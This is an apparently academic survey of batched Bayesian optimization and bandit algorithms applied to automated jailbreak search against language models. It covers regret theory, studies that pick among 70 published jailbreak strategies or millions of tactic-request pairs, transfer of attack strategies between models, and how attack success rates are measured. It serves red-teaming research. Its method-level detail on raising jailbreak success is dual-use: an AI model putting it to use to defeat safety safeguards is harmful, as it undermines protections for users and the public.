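Jiang and colleagues instead filled a batch by assuming that every query already in it had failed and updating the predictions accordingly, which better suits a search for a single jailbreak. With a greedy search, this comes provably close to maximizing the chance that at least one query in the batch succeeds. It makes sense to assume failure because a tester who needs only one success needs the second query only if the first fails. Suppose a prompt has a 40% chance of success, a near-copy would succeed in exactly the same cases, and an unrelated prompt has a 20% chance. Adding the near-copy leaves the chance of at least one success at 40%, while adding the unrelated prompt raises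 it to 52%.

### What information within a batch costs

Theorems about these methods usually concern regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best candidate:

R_T = Σ [f(x*) − f(x_t)], summed over queries t = 1 to T

Here x* is the best candidate. The best candidate tried so far falls short of x* by at most the average regret, R_T/T. For the sequential upper-confidence rule, the known bound on R_T grows roughly as √(T·α_T·γ_T), where α_T sets the width of the confidence intervals and γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most information that any T queries could provide about the function. γ_T grows slowly when the function is smooth, because each result also helps predict the values at nearby points.

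GP-BUCB has a problem that the sequential rule doesn't. By the end of a batch, it has reduced its standard deviations for answers it hasn't yet received, which makes it overconfident. Desautels and colleagues corrected this by widening the intervals, and proved that with high probability

R_T ≤ √(C₁ · T · e^(2C) · α_T · γ_T) + 2

The constant C₁ depends on the noise, and C is an upper limit on the information that the other B − 1 queries in a batch can add to what is already known. Batching therefore multiplies the bound by about e^C.

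Choosing a whole batch in advance can hurt the search more when the batch could reveal more information. A single query reveals ½·ln(1 + s²/σ²) units of information. Early in a search, the uncertainty about a prompt, s², may be as large as the noise, σ². Nine unrelated queries then reveal 3.1 units, and e^C is about 23. Once s² has fallen to 1% of σ², nine such queries reveal 0.045 units, and e^C is about 1.05.

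Without any special preparation, e^C usually has to grow at least in proportion to B. Desautels and colleagues therefore added an initial phase in which the searcher ignores all feedback and repeatedly queries the candidate it is most uncertain about. If this phase has T₀ queries, the information left for any later batch is at most

(B − 1)/T₀ · γ_T₀

This shrinks as T₀ grows, as long as γ grows more slowly than the number of queries. With a long enough initial phase, the factor no longer depends on B. It is about 2.1 for a linear kernel and 2.7 for a Matérn kernel, a common choice for functions that may be somewhat rough. The regret from the initial queries is additional.

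### Turning regret into rounds

Even a seemingly small constant factor in the regret can require many more queries. Suppose the average regret falls as 1/√T, and batching multiplies it by a factor c. The batched search then needs c² times as many queries to reach the same quality, because c/√(c²T) = 1/√T. At B queries per round, it takes c²/B times as many rounds as the sequential search.

The table applies this to a sequential search that needs 900 queries, compared with batches of 30.

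| Search | Queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 900 | 900 |
| Batches, c = 1 | 900 | 30 |
| Batches, c = 2 | 3,600 | 120 |
| Batches, c = √30 (about 5.5) | 27,000 | 900 |
| Batches, c = 30 | 810,000 | 27,000 |

If batching doubles the constant c, the tester sends four times as many queries but waits for 7.5 times fewer rounds. If c = √B, batching saves no time. A guarantee in which c grows in proportion to B cannot show that batching is ever worthwhile, so removing that growth mattered a great deal to the theory.

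These factors are upper limits, and batching hurt performance much less in experiments. Desautels and colleagues tested batches of ten against the sequential rule, with 100 runs per problem. On artificial functions, GP-BUCB fell behind during the first batch, when it had no feedback, and then performed about as well as sequential search for the same number of queries. Repeating the top candidate ten times or taking the top ten did poorly. On a vaccine-design problem with 45 chemical features per candidate, GP-BUCB also converged to the sequential rule's performance.

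Batching helped in a third test, where the task was to find the best of 116 electrode pairs for stimulating the spinal cords of injured rats, using data with many separate peaks. The sequential rule settled on the best pair in only 18 of 100 runs, and in the rest it never tried that pair within 200 queries. The batch methods succeeded in about 40% of runs. Desautels and colleagues attribute the difference to the first batch, which has to explore widely because nothing is known yet. Jiang and colleagues suggested a similar reason for their slightly better results with batches of five.

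### Exploring with the rest of the batch

*Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed GP-UCB-PE, an algorithm that avoids the initial phase. It chooses the first query of each batch with the upper-confidence rule and uses the other B − 1 to explore, each time picking the most uncertain candidate that could still plausibly be the best.

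They measured regret by the best query in each round, which suits a tester who cares only about the best find. For the same number of rounds, their bound is lower than the sequential one by a factor of about √B, or 5.5 for batches of 30. This is the c = 1 case in the table, where every query in a batch is as useful as a sequential one. The bound also avoids a factor that, for very smooth functions, makes GP-BUCB's regret bound grow doubly exponentially with the dimension of the search space.

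Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, point out that one step in Contal and colleagues' proof appears to use an unjustified inequality. The algorithm may still have the stated guarantee, but the √B improvement is not a safe basis for choosing a batch size until someone repairs the proof.

### How few rounds are enough?

Fixed batches of ten or 30 still take many rounds when the budget is large. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, showed that the number of rounds can be tiny if the batches grow. In each round, their algorithm queries the candidates it is most uncertain about. It then eliminates every candidate whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower bound, and the next round explores only the survivors. The i-th batch has about

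N_i = √(T · N_(i−1)), with N_0 = 1

queries. For a budget of 20,000, this gives batches of 142, 1,686, 5,807 and 10,777, with the remaining 1,588 in a fifth. BRT used about 2,000 rounds for the same budget. Yet Li and Scarlett proved that their regret grows at nearly the best rate possible for any method, including fully sequential ones. The number of rounds needed increases only as log log T, so squaring the budget adds about one round.

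Small early batches limit the number of queries sent while little is known, and later batches can be large because earlier rounds have eliminated the bad candidates. If a tester instead divides the budget of T queries into a fixed number of equal rounds, the first round contributes regret proportional to T. In simulations with 1,000 queries, Li and Scarlett found that the sequential rule had the lowest regret and that equal batches did much worse than growing ones, though the gap narrowed with more rounds.

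They also worked out how regret grows when the number of rounds is fixed. For very smooth functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as T^0.67 with two rounds, T^0.57 with three and T^0.53 with four, compared with T^0.50 for sequential search. Most of the benefit of feedback comes from the first few times the searcher uses it.

Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) proved in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* that choosing each batch size after seeing the previous results brings essentially no improvement in the worst case. A tester can therefore fix the batch sizes before the search begins without weakening the guarantee. Adjusting them during the search could still save queries on an easy target.

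According to Takeno and Iwazaki, elimination methods have strong guarantees but often perform poorly in practice. In August 2026, they published a better analysis of batched Thompson sampling, a more widely used method. For each query, the program draws a random function from the surrogate and picks the candidate that is best under that function. The draws differ, so the batch tends to spread out without any explicit rule.

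Earlier regret bounds for this method grew by a factor of roughly √B, which is large enough to cancel any saving in rounds from batching. Takeno and Iwazaki replaced the factor with an added term. Their proof separates the queries into two groups according to how uncertain the surrogate is about the chosen candidate. Only a limited number of queries can have high uncertainty, and together they add at most a fixed amount of regret. The rest add about as much regret as they would in a sequential search. The result needs no initial phase.

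A fixed amount that batching adds to the regret becomes negligible in a long search, but a factor that multiplies the regret matters at any length. Suppose sequential regret after T queries is 3√T and batches of 30 add a fixed 30. Sequential search then needs 900 queries to bring the average regret down to 0.1, and batched search needs about 1,440, or 48 rounds, which is 60% more. For an average of 0.01, sequential search needs 90,000 queries and batched search about 96,000, which is only 7% more.

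The new proof does not apply directly to GP-BUCB, because that algorithm's confidence intervals already contain a factor that grows with the batch size. Takeno and Iwazaki also simulated searches with up to 32 pending queries on a grid of 1,000 points. The number of pending queries had only a mild effect on regret, and the effect was especially mild with up to four.

### Why the guarantees don't transfer to prompts

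All these theorems assume a fixed set of candidates and a kernel that correctly describes how smooth the score is. Even BRT does not meet these conditions, because it estimates its kernel from the results as it goes. It also chooses queries by expected improvement and a determinant, not by any of the rules in the proofs above. The theorems therefore apply to BRT only by analogy. They suggest that a spread-out batch should do almost as well as sequential queries once the surrogate has learned most of the information a batch could provide.

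The smoothness assumption is doubtful for prompts. Changing up to three words raised BRT's failure rate on the Bloom pool from about 10% to 39%, so prompts that the target handles safely often have close neighbors that it handles unsafely. But the surrogate's predictions of which changes would help were right often enough to be useful, so the scores were not random. A surrogate would probably learn little from the random character changes in Best-of-N, where Hughes and colleagues found no significant pattern.

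#### The number of dimensions

The guarantees also weaken quickly as the number of dimensions grows, as the table shows for a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The second column applies to every search method, sequential or batched, on the hardest functions the kernel allows. The third column gives the length of GP-BUCB's initial phase for batches of ten, using the sharper estimate of information gain in Li and Scarlett's paper.

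| Dimensions | Increase in queries needed to halve the error | Initial queries for B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 times | 81 |
| 10 | 64 times | 729 |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 59,049 |
| 768 | about 10^93 times | more than 10^147 |

The guarantees are uninformative for a 768-dimensional embedding like BRT's. The August 2026 analysis doesn't help, because its added term grows with batch size and dimension at the same rate as the initial phase. By the formulas of Ma and colleagues, two rounds would be enough to match the best possible rate with 20,000 queries in 768 dimensions, because in the worst case even a sequential search would learn almost nothing from that many queries.

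BRT nevertheless found many times more failures than random choice. Real prompts probably occupy a small part of the embedding space, and only a few directions may matter for the score. The relevant dimension could then be low enough for the theory to be informative, but it can't be determined from the number of dimensions in the embedding. A linear kernel avoids the exponential growth, but with 768 dimensions and batches of ten, its initial phase would still take on the order of 100,000 queries.

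#### Regret and the first success

A tester looking for one jailbreak stops at the first success, and a regret bound has little to offer over so short a search. Let f(x) be the probability that prompt x works and p* the probability for the best prompt. The expected number of successes in T queries is then

p* · T − R_T

If the only guarantee is that R_T is at most √T, this number is certain to be positive only when T exceeds 1/p*². For p* = 5%, that threshold is 400 queries, or 1,600 if batching doubles the constant. Sending the best prompt repeatedly would take 20 queries on average to succeed once. Common attack budgets are much smaller than these thresholds. PAIR allows 90 queries, and Tan and colleagues ran their main tests with ten, fewer than the 50 random queries BRT sends before it fits its first surrogate.

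Regret doesn't match BRT's goal either, because a searcher can have zero regret by sending the best prompt every time, while BRT needs a new failure with each query. The closest theory for that goal is Jiang and colleagues' worst case for batching, in which the loss from batching grows almost in proportion to the batch size. This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which assume smoothness that Jiang and colleagues' example lacks.

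#### Attackers that write new prompts

Attackers like those in PAIR and TAP have no fixed set of candidates to rank, because the target model's answer may lead them to a prompt that nobody would have put in a pool beforehand. The standard theorems for batch Bayesian optimization do not account for prompts found this way.

These attackers also read the full text of each answer, while a Gaussian process receives only a score. GP-BUCB's regret bound grows with the amount of information a batch could reveal. By analogy, large batches should do more harm to an attacker that reads the answers than to one that sees only the scores. This extension of the theory is plausible, but no one has proved it for attackers of this kind.

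For a fixed pool of prompts, it would be easy to measure how much batching reduces the search's performance. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3 using recorded answers to 100,000 prompts, so a researcher could rerun the search with batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 without sending new queries. An attacker that writes its own prompts would need a live target, because no one can record the answers in advance.

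## Bandit selection of attack strategies when feedback arrives in batches

Dozens of jailbreak strategies are public, and the best one differs from target to target. A multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model for choosing among such options. It is named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and decides after each play which one to try next. In a jailbreak search, each option, or arm, is a known strategy that a program can apply to any harmful request, and the reward is 1 if the judge counts the answer as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

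PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every behavior, while a bandit carries its results from one behavior to the next. A strategy that worked on the last 50 behaviors therefore becomes the most likely choice for the 51st. The bandit has to divide its queries between exploration (trying strategies it has rarely tried) and exploitation (using the one that has worked best so far).

### A bandit over 70 known strategies

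Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked whether a person with no expertise could find the right strategy for a given model this way. They collected 70 published strategies and 11,279 harmful requests, and tested 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. In their main experiment, the program explored on 9,036 requests, sending one query for each and updating its preferences after every answer. It then applied what it had learned to 1,239 new requests without further updates.

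They compared several learning algorithms. EXP3 keeps a weight for each strategy and picks strategies at random in proportion to their weights. In its usual form, it updates the weight of the strategy it has just tried, i, like this:

w_i ← w_i · exp(η · r / p_i)

Here r is the reward, η is the learning rate, and p_i is the probability that the program picked strategy i. Dividing by p_i compensates for the program seldom trying some strategies. Thompson sampling works as it does in Bayesian optimization, except that the program draws a success rate for each strategy rather than drawing a random function. LinUCB predicts success from a numerical representation of the request and adds a bonus for uncertainty, like the upper-confidence rules in Bayesian optimization.

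Randomized Weighted Majority (RWM) also keeps weights, but it needs the result of every strategy on every request. That takes 70 queries per request instead of one, which comes to about 630,000 queries for the exploration phase. Shukla and colleagues included it as a reference point, not as a practical attack.

The table gives average success rates across the 15 models in a harder version of the test, in which the program explored in five subject areas, such as finance and healthcare, and then attacked in a sixth. Every algorithm's average was within about six percentage points of the main result.

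| Algorithm | Uses the content of the request | Queries per request while exploring | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWM | No | 70 | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | No | 1 | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | No | 1 | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1 | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | Yes | 1 | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | Yes | 1 | 47.2% |

The baseline in the main experiment was uniform choice, which picks one of the 70 strategies at random for each request. Thompson sampling beat this baseline by 37 points, and EXP3 beat it by 27. RWM scored less than two points higher than Thompson sampling and used 70 times as many queries.

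Much of this gain came from matching the strategy to the model. One widely known strategy averaged 73% across the 15 models but reached only 6% on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Thompson sampling reached 49% on that model by settling on strategies that few people would have tried first.

The success rates above look high partly because the requests were easy. Plain requests with no strategy succeeded 44% of the time on average, so 44% is the baseline for comparison.

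### Removing the best strategies

A bandit can only succeed if some of the strategies available to it are effective. To test this, Shukla and colleagues ranked the strategies by average success rate across all 15 models and removed the best ones. With the top 60 removed, RWM, EXP3 and LinUCB still succeeded on about 50% of requests, while uniform choice fell to about 20%.

The ten remaining strategies were the worst on average, but a strategy that fails on most models may still work on a few. Learners can find those exceptions, which probably explains most of their 30-point advantage over uniform choice. But the learners' 50% is only slightly better than the 44% for plain requests, and the 20% for uniform choice is much worse. Most of the ten strategies evidently made the requests less effective, and much of the learners' success came from avoiding those strategies.

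Another test varied the number of good strategies available to the learners. Of the 70 strategies, 16 counted as good because they averaged at least 60% across the models. The test always included the other 54 and added between 0 and 16 of the good ones. The learners' success rates barely changed, and every learner beat uniform choice throughout.

Shukla and colleagues describe this as a search for a needle in a haystack, with a few famous strategies as the needles. The results were just as good without those strategies, so the learners did not depend on them, and the other 54 must have included something that worked well on nearly every model. The test is weaker evidence of how the learners would do on a target where only one strategy in 70 works.

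### When learning across behaviors pays

Trying all the strategies equally often during exploration costs nothing compared with uniform choice, because it is uniform choice. The gain comes afterwards. If the program explores on E of N requests and then uses a strategy with success rate p_best, its average gain over uniform choice is

(1 − E/N) · (p_best − p_mean)

where p_mean is the average over all strategies. Trying 70 strategies 20 times each takes 1,400 queries. With 10,000 requests, the program keeps 86% of the possible gain. With 100 requests and one query for each, it runs out of requests before it has tried every strategy twice.

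Success rates rose with the length of the exploration phase. When Shukla and colleagues skipped that phase and let the program learn on the 1,239 test requests alone, or about 18 per strategy, success rates dropped sharply for the learners that receive one result at a time. RWM did about as well as before, because it received the results of all 70 strategies on every request.

The second factor in the formula is large only if the same strategy works on many different requests. That seems true here. Exploring on other subject areas did almost no harm, and Thompson sampling, which ignores what the request is about, beat all three algorithms that take it into account. Those three may also have done poorly because of how the program represented the requests, and Shukla and colleagues could not fully explain the poor results.

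A tester can also learn which strategies work on one model and use them to attack another. With EXP3, exploring on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave an 87% success rate on the 27-billion-parameter version, compared with 89% when exploring on the larger model directly. In a small preliminary test, exploring on Llama 3.1 8B gave only 21% on Grok, a commercial model. Where this transfer works, the tester can run the slow sequential part of the search on a cheap local model and send the real target only a single large batch.

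The final phase also suits batching because the program has stopped learning and can send several of its preferred strategies for each request at the same time. With five different strategies per request, the average success rate rose to as much as 97%.

### Choosing among millions of combinations

With 70 arms, a program can try each one many times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with far more. It pairs one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 short descriptions of jailbreak tactics, which an earlier project had collected from the internet. An attacker model then writes a prompt from the pair. There are about 670 million possible pairs, so the program can test hardly any of them in 10,000 trials.

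To generalize from the pairs it has tried, the program trains a small neural network with 2,201 weights. In each trial:

1. The program draws 500 random pairs and converts each text into ten numbers that reflect its meaning.
2. The network estimates a success rate for each pair, and its uncertainty about that rate.
3. The program chooses a pair by Thompson sampling, using those estimates.
4. The attacker writes the prompt, the target answers and the judge scores the answer.
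5. The program updates the network, then starts the next trial. It never reuses a pair that has succeeded.

The learner therefore gets an update after every trial. Zymet and colleagues ran it in two settings, one that explores widely and one that concentrates on what has worked, and compared both with choosing pairs at random. The table shows the number of successes in 10,000 trials and, in parentheses, how many different requests they covered.

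| Target model | Random pairs | Exploring learner | Concentrating learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama 3 70B, the concentrating learner had five times as many successes as random choice but covered only 22% more requests, because it kept returning with new tactics to requests that the target answers easily. For a tester who wants to know how many behaviors a model can be made to carry out, the exploring learner did better, covering 53% more requests than random choice. The learner also picks its own requests, so part of its higher success rate comes from choosing easier ones, which a tester with a fixed list of behaviors can't do.

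Zymet and colleagues ran a test with fixed behaviors, the 400 in HarmBench. They trained the concentrating learner for 10,000 trials, froze it, and let it choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts per behavior. It succeeded on 100% of behaviors against Mistral 7B and 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best earlier method in their comparison had reached 97.6% and 67.2%. They took those earlier figures from another paper and did not test random tactics with 150 attempts. A pair chosen at random works about 9% of the time on Llama 3 70B, so 150 random attempts might also have succeeded on most of the behaviors.

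Their transfer tests give a rough idea of how much a learner gains from the target's own feedback. A learner trained on Mistral 7B and then frozen succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random pairs and 45.0% for a learner trained on Llama 3 70B during the trials. The frozen learner thus achieved almost half of the gain over random pairs without using any of the target's answers. In the other direction, from Llama 3 70B to Mistral 7B, it achieved nearly all of the gain, with a success rate of 55.5% compared with 56.7% for the learner trained on the target. These comparisons slightly favor the frozen learner because its figures don't include an early period when it was still learning.

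### Batch size remains untested

Neither study varied the batch size. Shukla and colleagues updated their learners after every query, and Zymet and colleagues after every trial. Zymet and colleagues tested changes to the network, the text representation and the number of candidates, but not to how often the learner updates. Their learner took about as long to run as random choice, 10 to 12 hours, so the timings don't show how much time parallel trials would have saved.

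Shukla and colleagues came close to testing the extreme case. They considered trying all 70 strategies on 129 requests, which takes about as many queries as their exploration phase, and then using the most successful one. These queries could all go out in one batch. They rejected the method because an unlucky order of requests can mislead it. For Llama 3.1 70B, they constructed an order in which the first 129 requests favored a strategy that later succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same order.

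A tester can avoid this problem by shuffling the requests. With 129 random requests, the standard error of each measured success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points. The tester might pick the second- or third-best strategy by mistake, but would almost never choose one that works 5% of the time over one that works 67% of the time. The paper's main results don't include a comparison on a random sample, which would have shown how much the 9,036 sequential updates helped.

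The existing records show how every strategy performed on every request for all 15 models, about 12 million judged answers in total, and the models were run without randomness. Anyone with access to these records could therefore replay the learners with batches of any size without sending new queries.

### How many updates low regret requires

Until someone runs that test, the best guide is the mathematics of batched bandits, much of which concerns regret, as in Bayesian optimization. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) studies regret for clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and learn one group's results before treating the next.

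The policy for two arms tries both equally often in the first batch. If one is clearly better, it uses that arm from then on; otherwise, it keeps trying both. In the last batch, it commits to the arm with the higher average.

With two batches, the worst-case regret is lowest when the first batch has about T^(2/3) queries out of a total of T. Suppose the first batch has t queries, split evenly between two arms. If one arm is far better than the other, half of the batch is wasted, so the regret is proportional to t. If the arms differ by only about 1/√t, the first batch is too small to separate them reliably, and the policy may use the worse arm for the rest of the search, with a regret of about T/√t. These two regrets are equal when t = T^(2/3), so the worst-case regret is also about T^(2/3).

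With M batches, let t_m be the number of queries completed by the end of batch m. The same reasoning requires t_1 and every ratio t_m/√t_(m−1) to equal the same number, a. This gives t_2 = a^(3/2), t_3 = a^(7/4) and so on, until t_M = T. Solving for a gives the regret, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For T = 10,000, the formula gives these values:

| Batches | Batch sizes | Regret, ignoring constants and the number of arms |
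|---|---|---|
| 2 | 464, then 9,536 | 464 |
| 3 | 193, then 2,490 and 7,317 | 193 |
| 4 | 136, then 1,449, 3,827 and 4,588 | 136 |
| 10,000 (sequential) | 1 each | 100 |

Each added batch roughly halves the difference between the exponent and its sequential value of 1/2, so about log log T batches are enough to match sequential play. Li and Scarlett later found the same exponents for very smooth functions in Bayesian optimization.

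The theorem assumes that each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution without extreme outliers, and that the learner knows T in advance. Yes-or-no rewards meet the outlier condition. The other assumptions hold if the tester shuffles the requests, sets the budget beforehand and attacks a model that nobody updates during the search.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to any number of arms, K. Its policy tries all remaining arms equally often in each batch, then drops those that are clearly worse than the leader. The regret is larger by a factor of about √K, under similar assumptions about the rewards. The paper also proves that no policy can do substantially better, even one that chooses each batch size after seeing the earlier results, so about log log T batches are necessary as well as sufficient. In its simulations,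 four batches came close to sequential play.

With 70 strategies and T = 10,000, the factor √K raises the four-batch figure from 136 to about 1,140 and the sequential figure from 100 to about 840, so their ratio stays the same. However, a first batch of 136 queries would try each strategy only about twice, which is too few trials to eliminate many of them, so a tester with this many strategies would probably want a larger first batch.

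#### Easy choices and changing rewards

A worst-case bound describes arms that are hard to tell apart. When one arm is much better, a sequential learner notices after a few queries, while a batched learner has to wait for the batch to finish. Perchet and colleagues give a second bound for this situation, using a different set of batch sizes. If the arms differ by Δ, the regret is at most about

(T / log T)^(1/M) · log(TΔ²) / Δ

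The second part, log(TΔ²)/Δ, is what a sequential learner achieves. For T = 10,000, the first part multiplies it by 33 with two batches, 5.7 with four and 2.7 with seven. Matching sequential play on easy problems thus takes about log T batches instead of log log T. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that about log T batches are enough with more than two arms, and *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) reaches a similar result for a batched form of Thompson sampling, the practical algorithm that did best in Shukla and colleagues' tests.

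A few batches are not enough if the rewards can change unfavorably. Suppose an opponent divides T queries into M equal batches and flips a coin before each batch to decide which of two strategies will work in it. The learner can succeed on no more than half the queries on average, while the strategy that works more often succeeds on about 0.4·T/√M more than half. With T = 10,000 and four batches, that difference is about 1,900 queries, compared with 40 if the opponent flips the coin before every query. EXP3 has a guarantee against such opponents when it updates after every query, and Shukla and colleagues cite guarantees of this kind as a reason to use bandits. A tester who updates only four times loses most of that protection, but doesn't need it if the model is fixed and the requests are shuffled.

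### Finding one good strategy

Regret counts every failed query during the search, which makes sense in a clinical trial, where each failure affects a patient. A red team usually cares more about finding a strategy that works. Pure exploration fits this goal better because it counts only the queries needed to identify a good arm.

Updating the choice of strategies only a few times can save nearly as many queries as updating it after every trial. Telling apart two strategies whose success rates differ by Δ takes about c/Δ² trials of each, where c depends on how certain the tester wants to be. Suppose the best of 70 strategies works 70% of the time, the next 60%, and the other 68 only 20%. In a single batch, every strategy needs enough trials to separate the top two, so the total is 70 × 100c = 7,000c queries. With two rounds, the tester can eliminate the 68 weak strategies after 4c trials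 of each strategy, then give the remaining two 96c more each. The total is 472c, about a fifteenth as many. A fully sequential search would need about the same number, because it would still have to compare the top two many times.

The tester in this example knew the differences in advance. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) gives a method that does not need that knowledge. It eliminates arms that are more than 1/2 worse than the leader in the first round, more than 1/4 worse in the second, more than 1/8 worse in the third, and so on. It needs at most 1 + ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ rounds to find an arm within ε of the best, which is five rounds for ε = 0.1.

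"Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits" studies k players who search in parallel for an arm whose expected reward is within ε of the best, and who occasionally share their results. If they can share on the order of log(1/ε) times, they are together about k times as fast as one player, which is the ideal. If they can share only R times, the speed-up is about ε^(2/R)·k. For 100 players and ε = 0.1, the speed-up is about 10 with two rounds of sharing and 32 with four.

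Hillel and colleagues also studied players who share results only once, at the end. Each player runs its own sequential search on a random subset of the arms, then spends half of its budget measuring the arm that looked best. The players identify the best arm if enough of them arrive at it independently. With k players the speed-up is √k, so 100 players are only about ten times as fast as one. Hillel and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general in this setting, apart from logarithmic factors.

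This arrangement resembles PAIR's parallel streams more than a single batch, because each player still learns from its own results. The theorems assume independent rewards between 0 and 1 with fixed averages. The √k result also requires √k to be at most the number of arms. It allows the players to fail one time in three, though repeating the procedure reduces the failure rate.

#### Fixed batches and repeated trials

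Jun, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Top Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits with Batch Arm Pulls*, considered batches of a fixed size b. Their method spreads each batch evenly over the remaining arms and drops an arm, or accepts it as one of the best, once the results are clear. If a comparable sequential method needs T queries, theirs needs about T/b batches, plus a term proportional to log n for n arms. Batching therefore adds few queries as long as the search takes many more than log n batches (log n is about 4 for 70 arms).

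Their theorem assumes independent rewards between 0 and 1 and a clear boundary between the best arms and the rest. It also allows for a limit on how often one arm can appear in a batch. If that limit is at least half the batch size, it has no effect on the result. A lower limit hurts most when two arms are nearly tied, because only those two are left at the end of the search, and they can't fill the batch.

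In jailbreak testing, there can be a limit on how many times a strategy is worth trying. When the target runs at temperature 0, repeating a prompt yields almost no new information, so a fixed strategy gives only one useful result per behavior. With 100 behaviors, a tester can usefully try each fixed strategy at most 100 times, whether in one batch or many.

#### Five rounds for any realistic number of arms

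Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, worked out how many queries a search needs when the number of rounds is fixed. To find the k best of n arms in r rounds, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to use about

(n/Δ²) · (log^(r) n + log(k/δ))

queries, where Δ is the difference between the k-th best arm and the next one. The symbol log^(r) n means taking the logarithm r times in a row, stopping at 1. This number shrinks so quickly that five rounds are enough to match the best possible worst-case result for any realistic n. Their method eliminates a larger share of the arms in each round, which leaves more queries for each survivor.

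For one best arm out of 70 and δ = 0.1, with logarithms to base 2, the expression in parentheses is 9.5 for one round, 5.9 for two, 4.7 for three and 4.3 for four. By this measure, a single batch needs about twice as many queries as a search with no limit on rounds. The factor is smaller than the 15 in the earlier example because the theorem concerns the worst case, where every other arm is close to the best and eliminating arms early saves little. Feedback helps more when many strategies are clearly bad, as they probably are on a hardened target.

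The theorem assumes that the tester knows a lower bound on Δ, but red teams usually don't know one. It also assumes that the best arms are unique, but a tester who needs only one good strategy can stop much sooner. Of Shukla and colleagues' 70 strategies, 16 averaged at least 60%, so a random ten would include at least one of the 16 94% of the time.

### When each refinement creates a new arm

All these theorems assume a fixed list of arms and enough queries to try each one several times. Zymet and colleagues' search doesn't meet the second condition, because it chooses among 670 million pairs. The worst-case regret for K arms grows as √(KT), which is more than T whenever K is larger than T. Regret over T queries can't exceed T anyway, so the theorems give no useful bound for this search. The search succeeds because similar texts tend to have similar success rates, and the number of updates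 it needs depends on how quickly the network learns those similarities.

Attackers like PAIR's also violate the first condition, because each refined prompt is a new arm that the attacker creates only after receiving an earlier answer.

Suppose a jailbreak takes six successive refinements, each with ten possible directions, and the target's answer to each prompt reveals the right direction for the next. A sequential attacker needs seven queries, including the opening prompt. An attacker with a single batch would have to try all one million combinations. With two rounds, the attacker can first send the opening prompt and every path of up to two refinements, which makes 111 prompts. The answers reveal the first three directions, leaving 1,000 combinations for the second round. An attacker with M rounds has to guess about 6/M steps ahead in each, so the largest batch needs about 10^(6/M) prompts.

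As with fixed arms, the first extra round saves the most. But to keep the batches small, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the length of the path, whereas with fixed arms it grows only as log log T or log T. Real answers seldom show the next step so clearly, and the useful path may be short. PAIR's attacker gained little after the third step against Vicuna, and a path of that length needs only three rounds.

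## The comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation: what a success rate measures

Most evidence on whether feedback helps comes from comparing the success rates of two attacks, which is informative only if both rates measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines a published case in which one attack had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one.

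### 392 responses against one

Generation Exploitation, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, varies the target model's decoding settings while leaving the harmful request unchanged. These settings, such as the temperature, control how the model picks each next token. The attack tries 49 settings and samples eight responses under each, 392 in total. A scoring model picks the most promising response, and a separate judge decides whether it succeeded.

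Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation on Llama 2 13B Chat. They also ran GCG, the gradient-based attack, for 500 steps and sampled one response to its final prompt. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests, and they concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues write out the estimand behind each figure, meaning the quantity that the measured rate is supposed to estimate:

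GCG: Pr[ J(L(τ₅₀₀(x); φ₀)) = 1 ]

Generation Exploitation: Pr[ max over φ and k of J(L_k(x; φ)) = 1 ]

x is a harmful request drawn at random, L(x; φ) is the target's response under decoding settings φ, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. τ₅₀₀(x) is the request with the string GCG found after 500 steps, φ₀ is the one setting used with GCG, and k indexes the eight responses per setting. The first quantity is a one-shot ASR. The second is ASR@392, the share of requests with at least one success in 392 attempts, because the maximum is 1 if any response succeeds.

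If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. At least one of 392 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore arise even if GCG's prompts were better than the plain requests. (The second formula simplifies slightly by letting the judge pick the response. In a replication, using the scoring model instead lowered the rate only modestly.)

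Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A fairer test would take 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produces during its search and count the attack as successful if any of them worked. GCG would probably have scored much higher, since extra answers helped it a lot in Beyer and colleagues' tests.

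### What the decoding settings contributed

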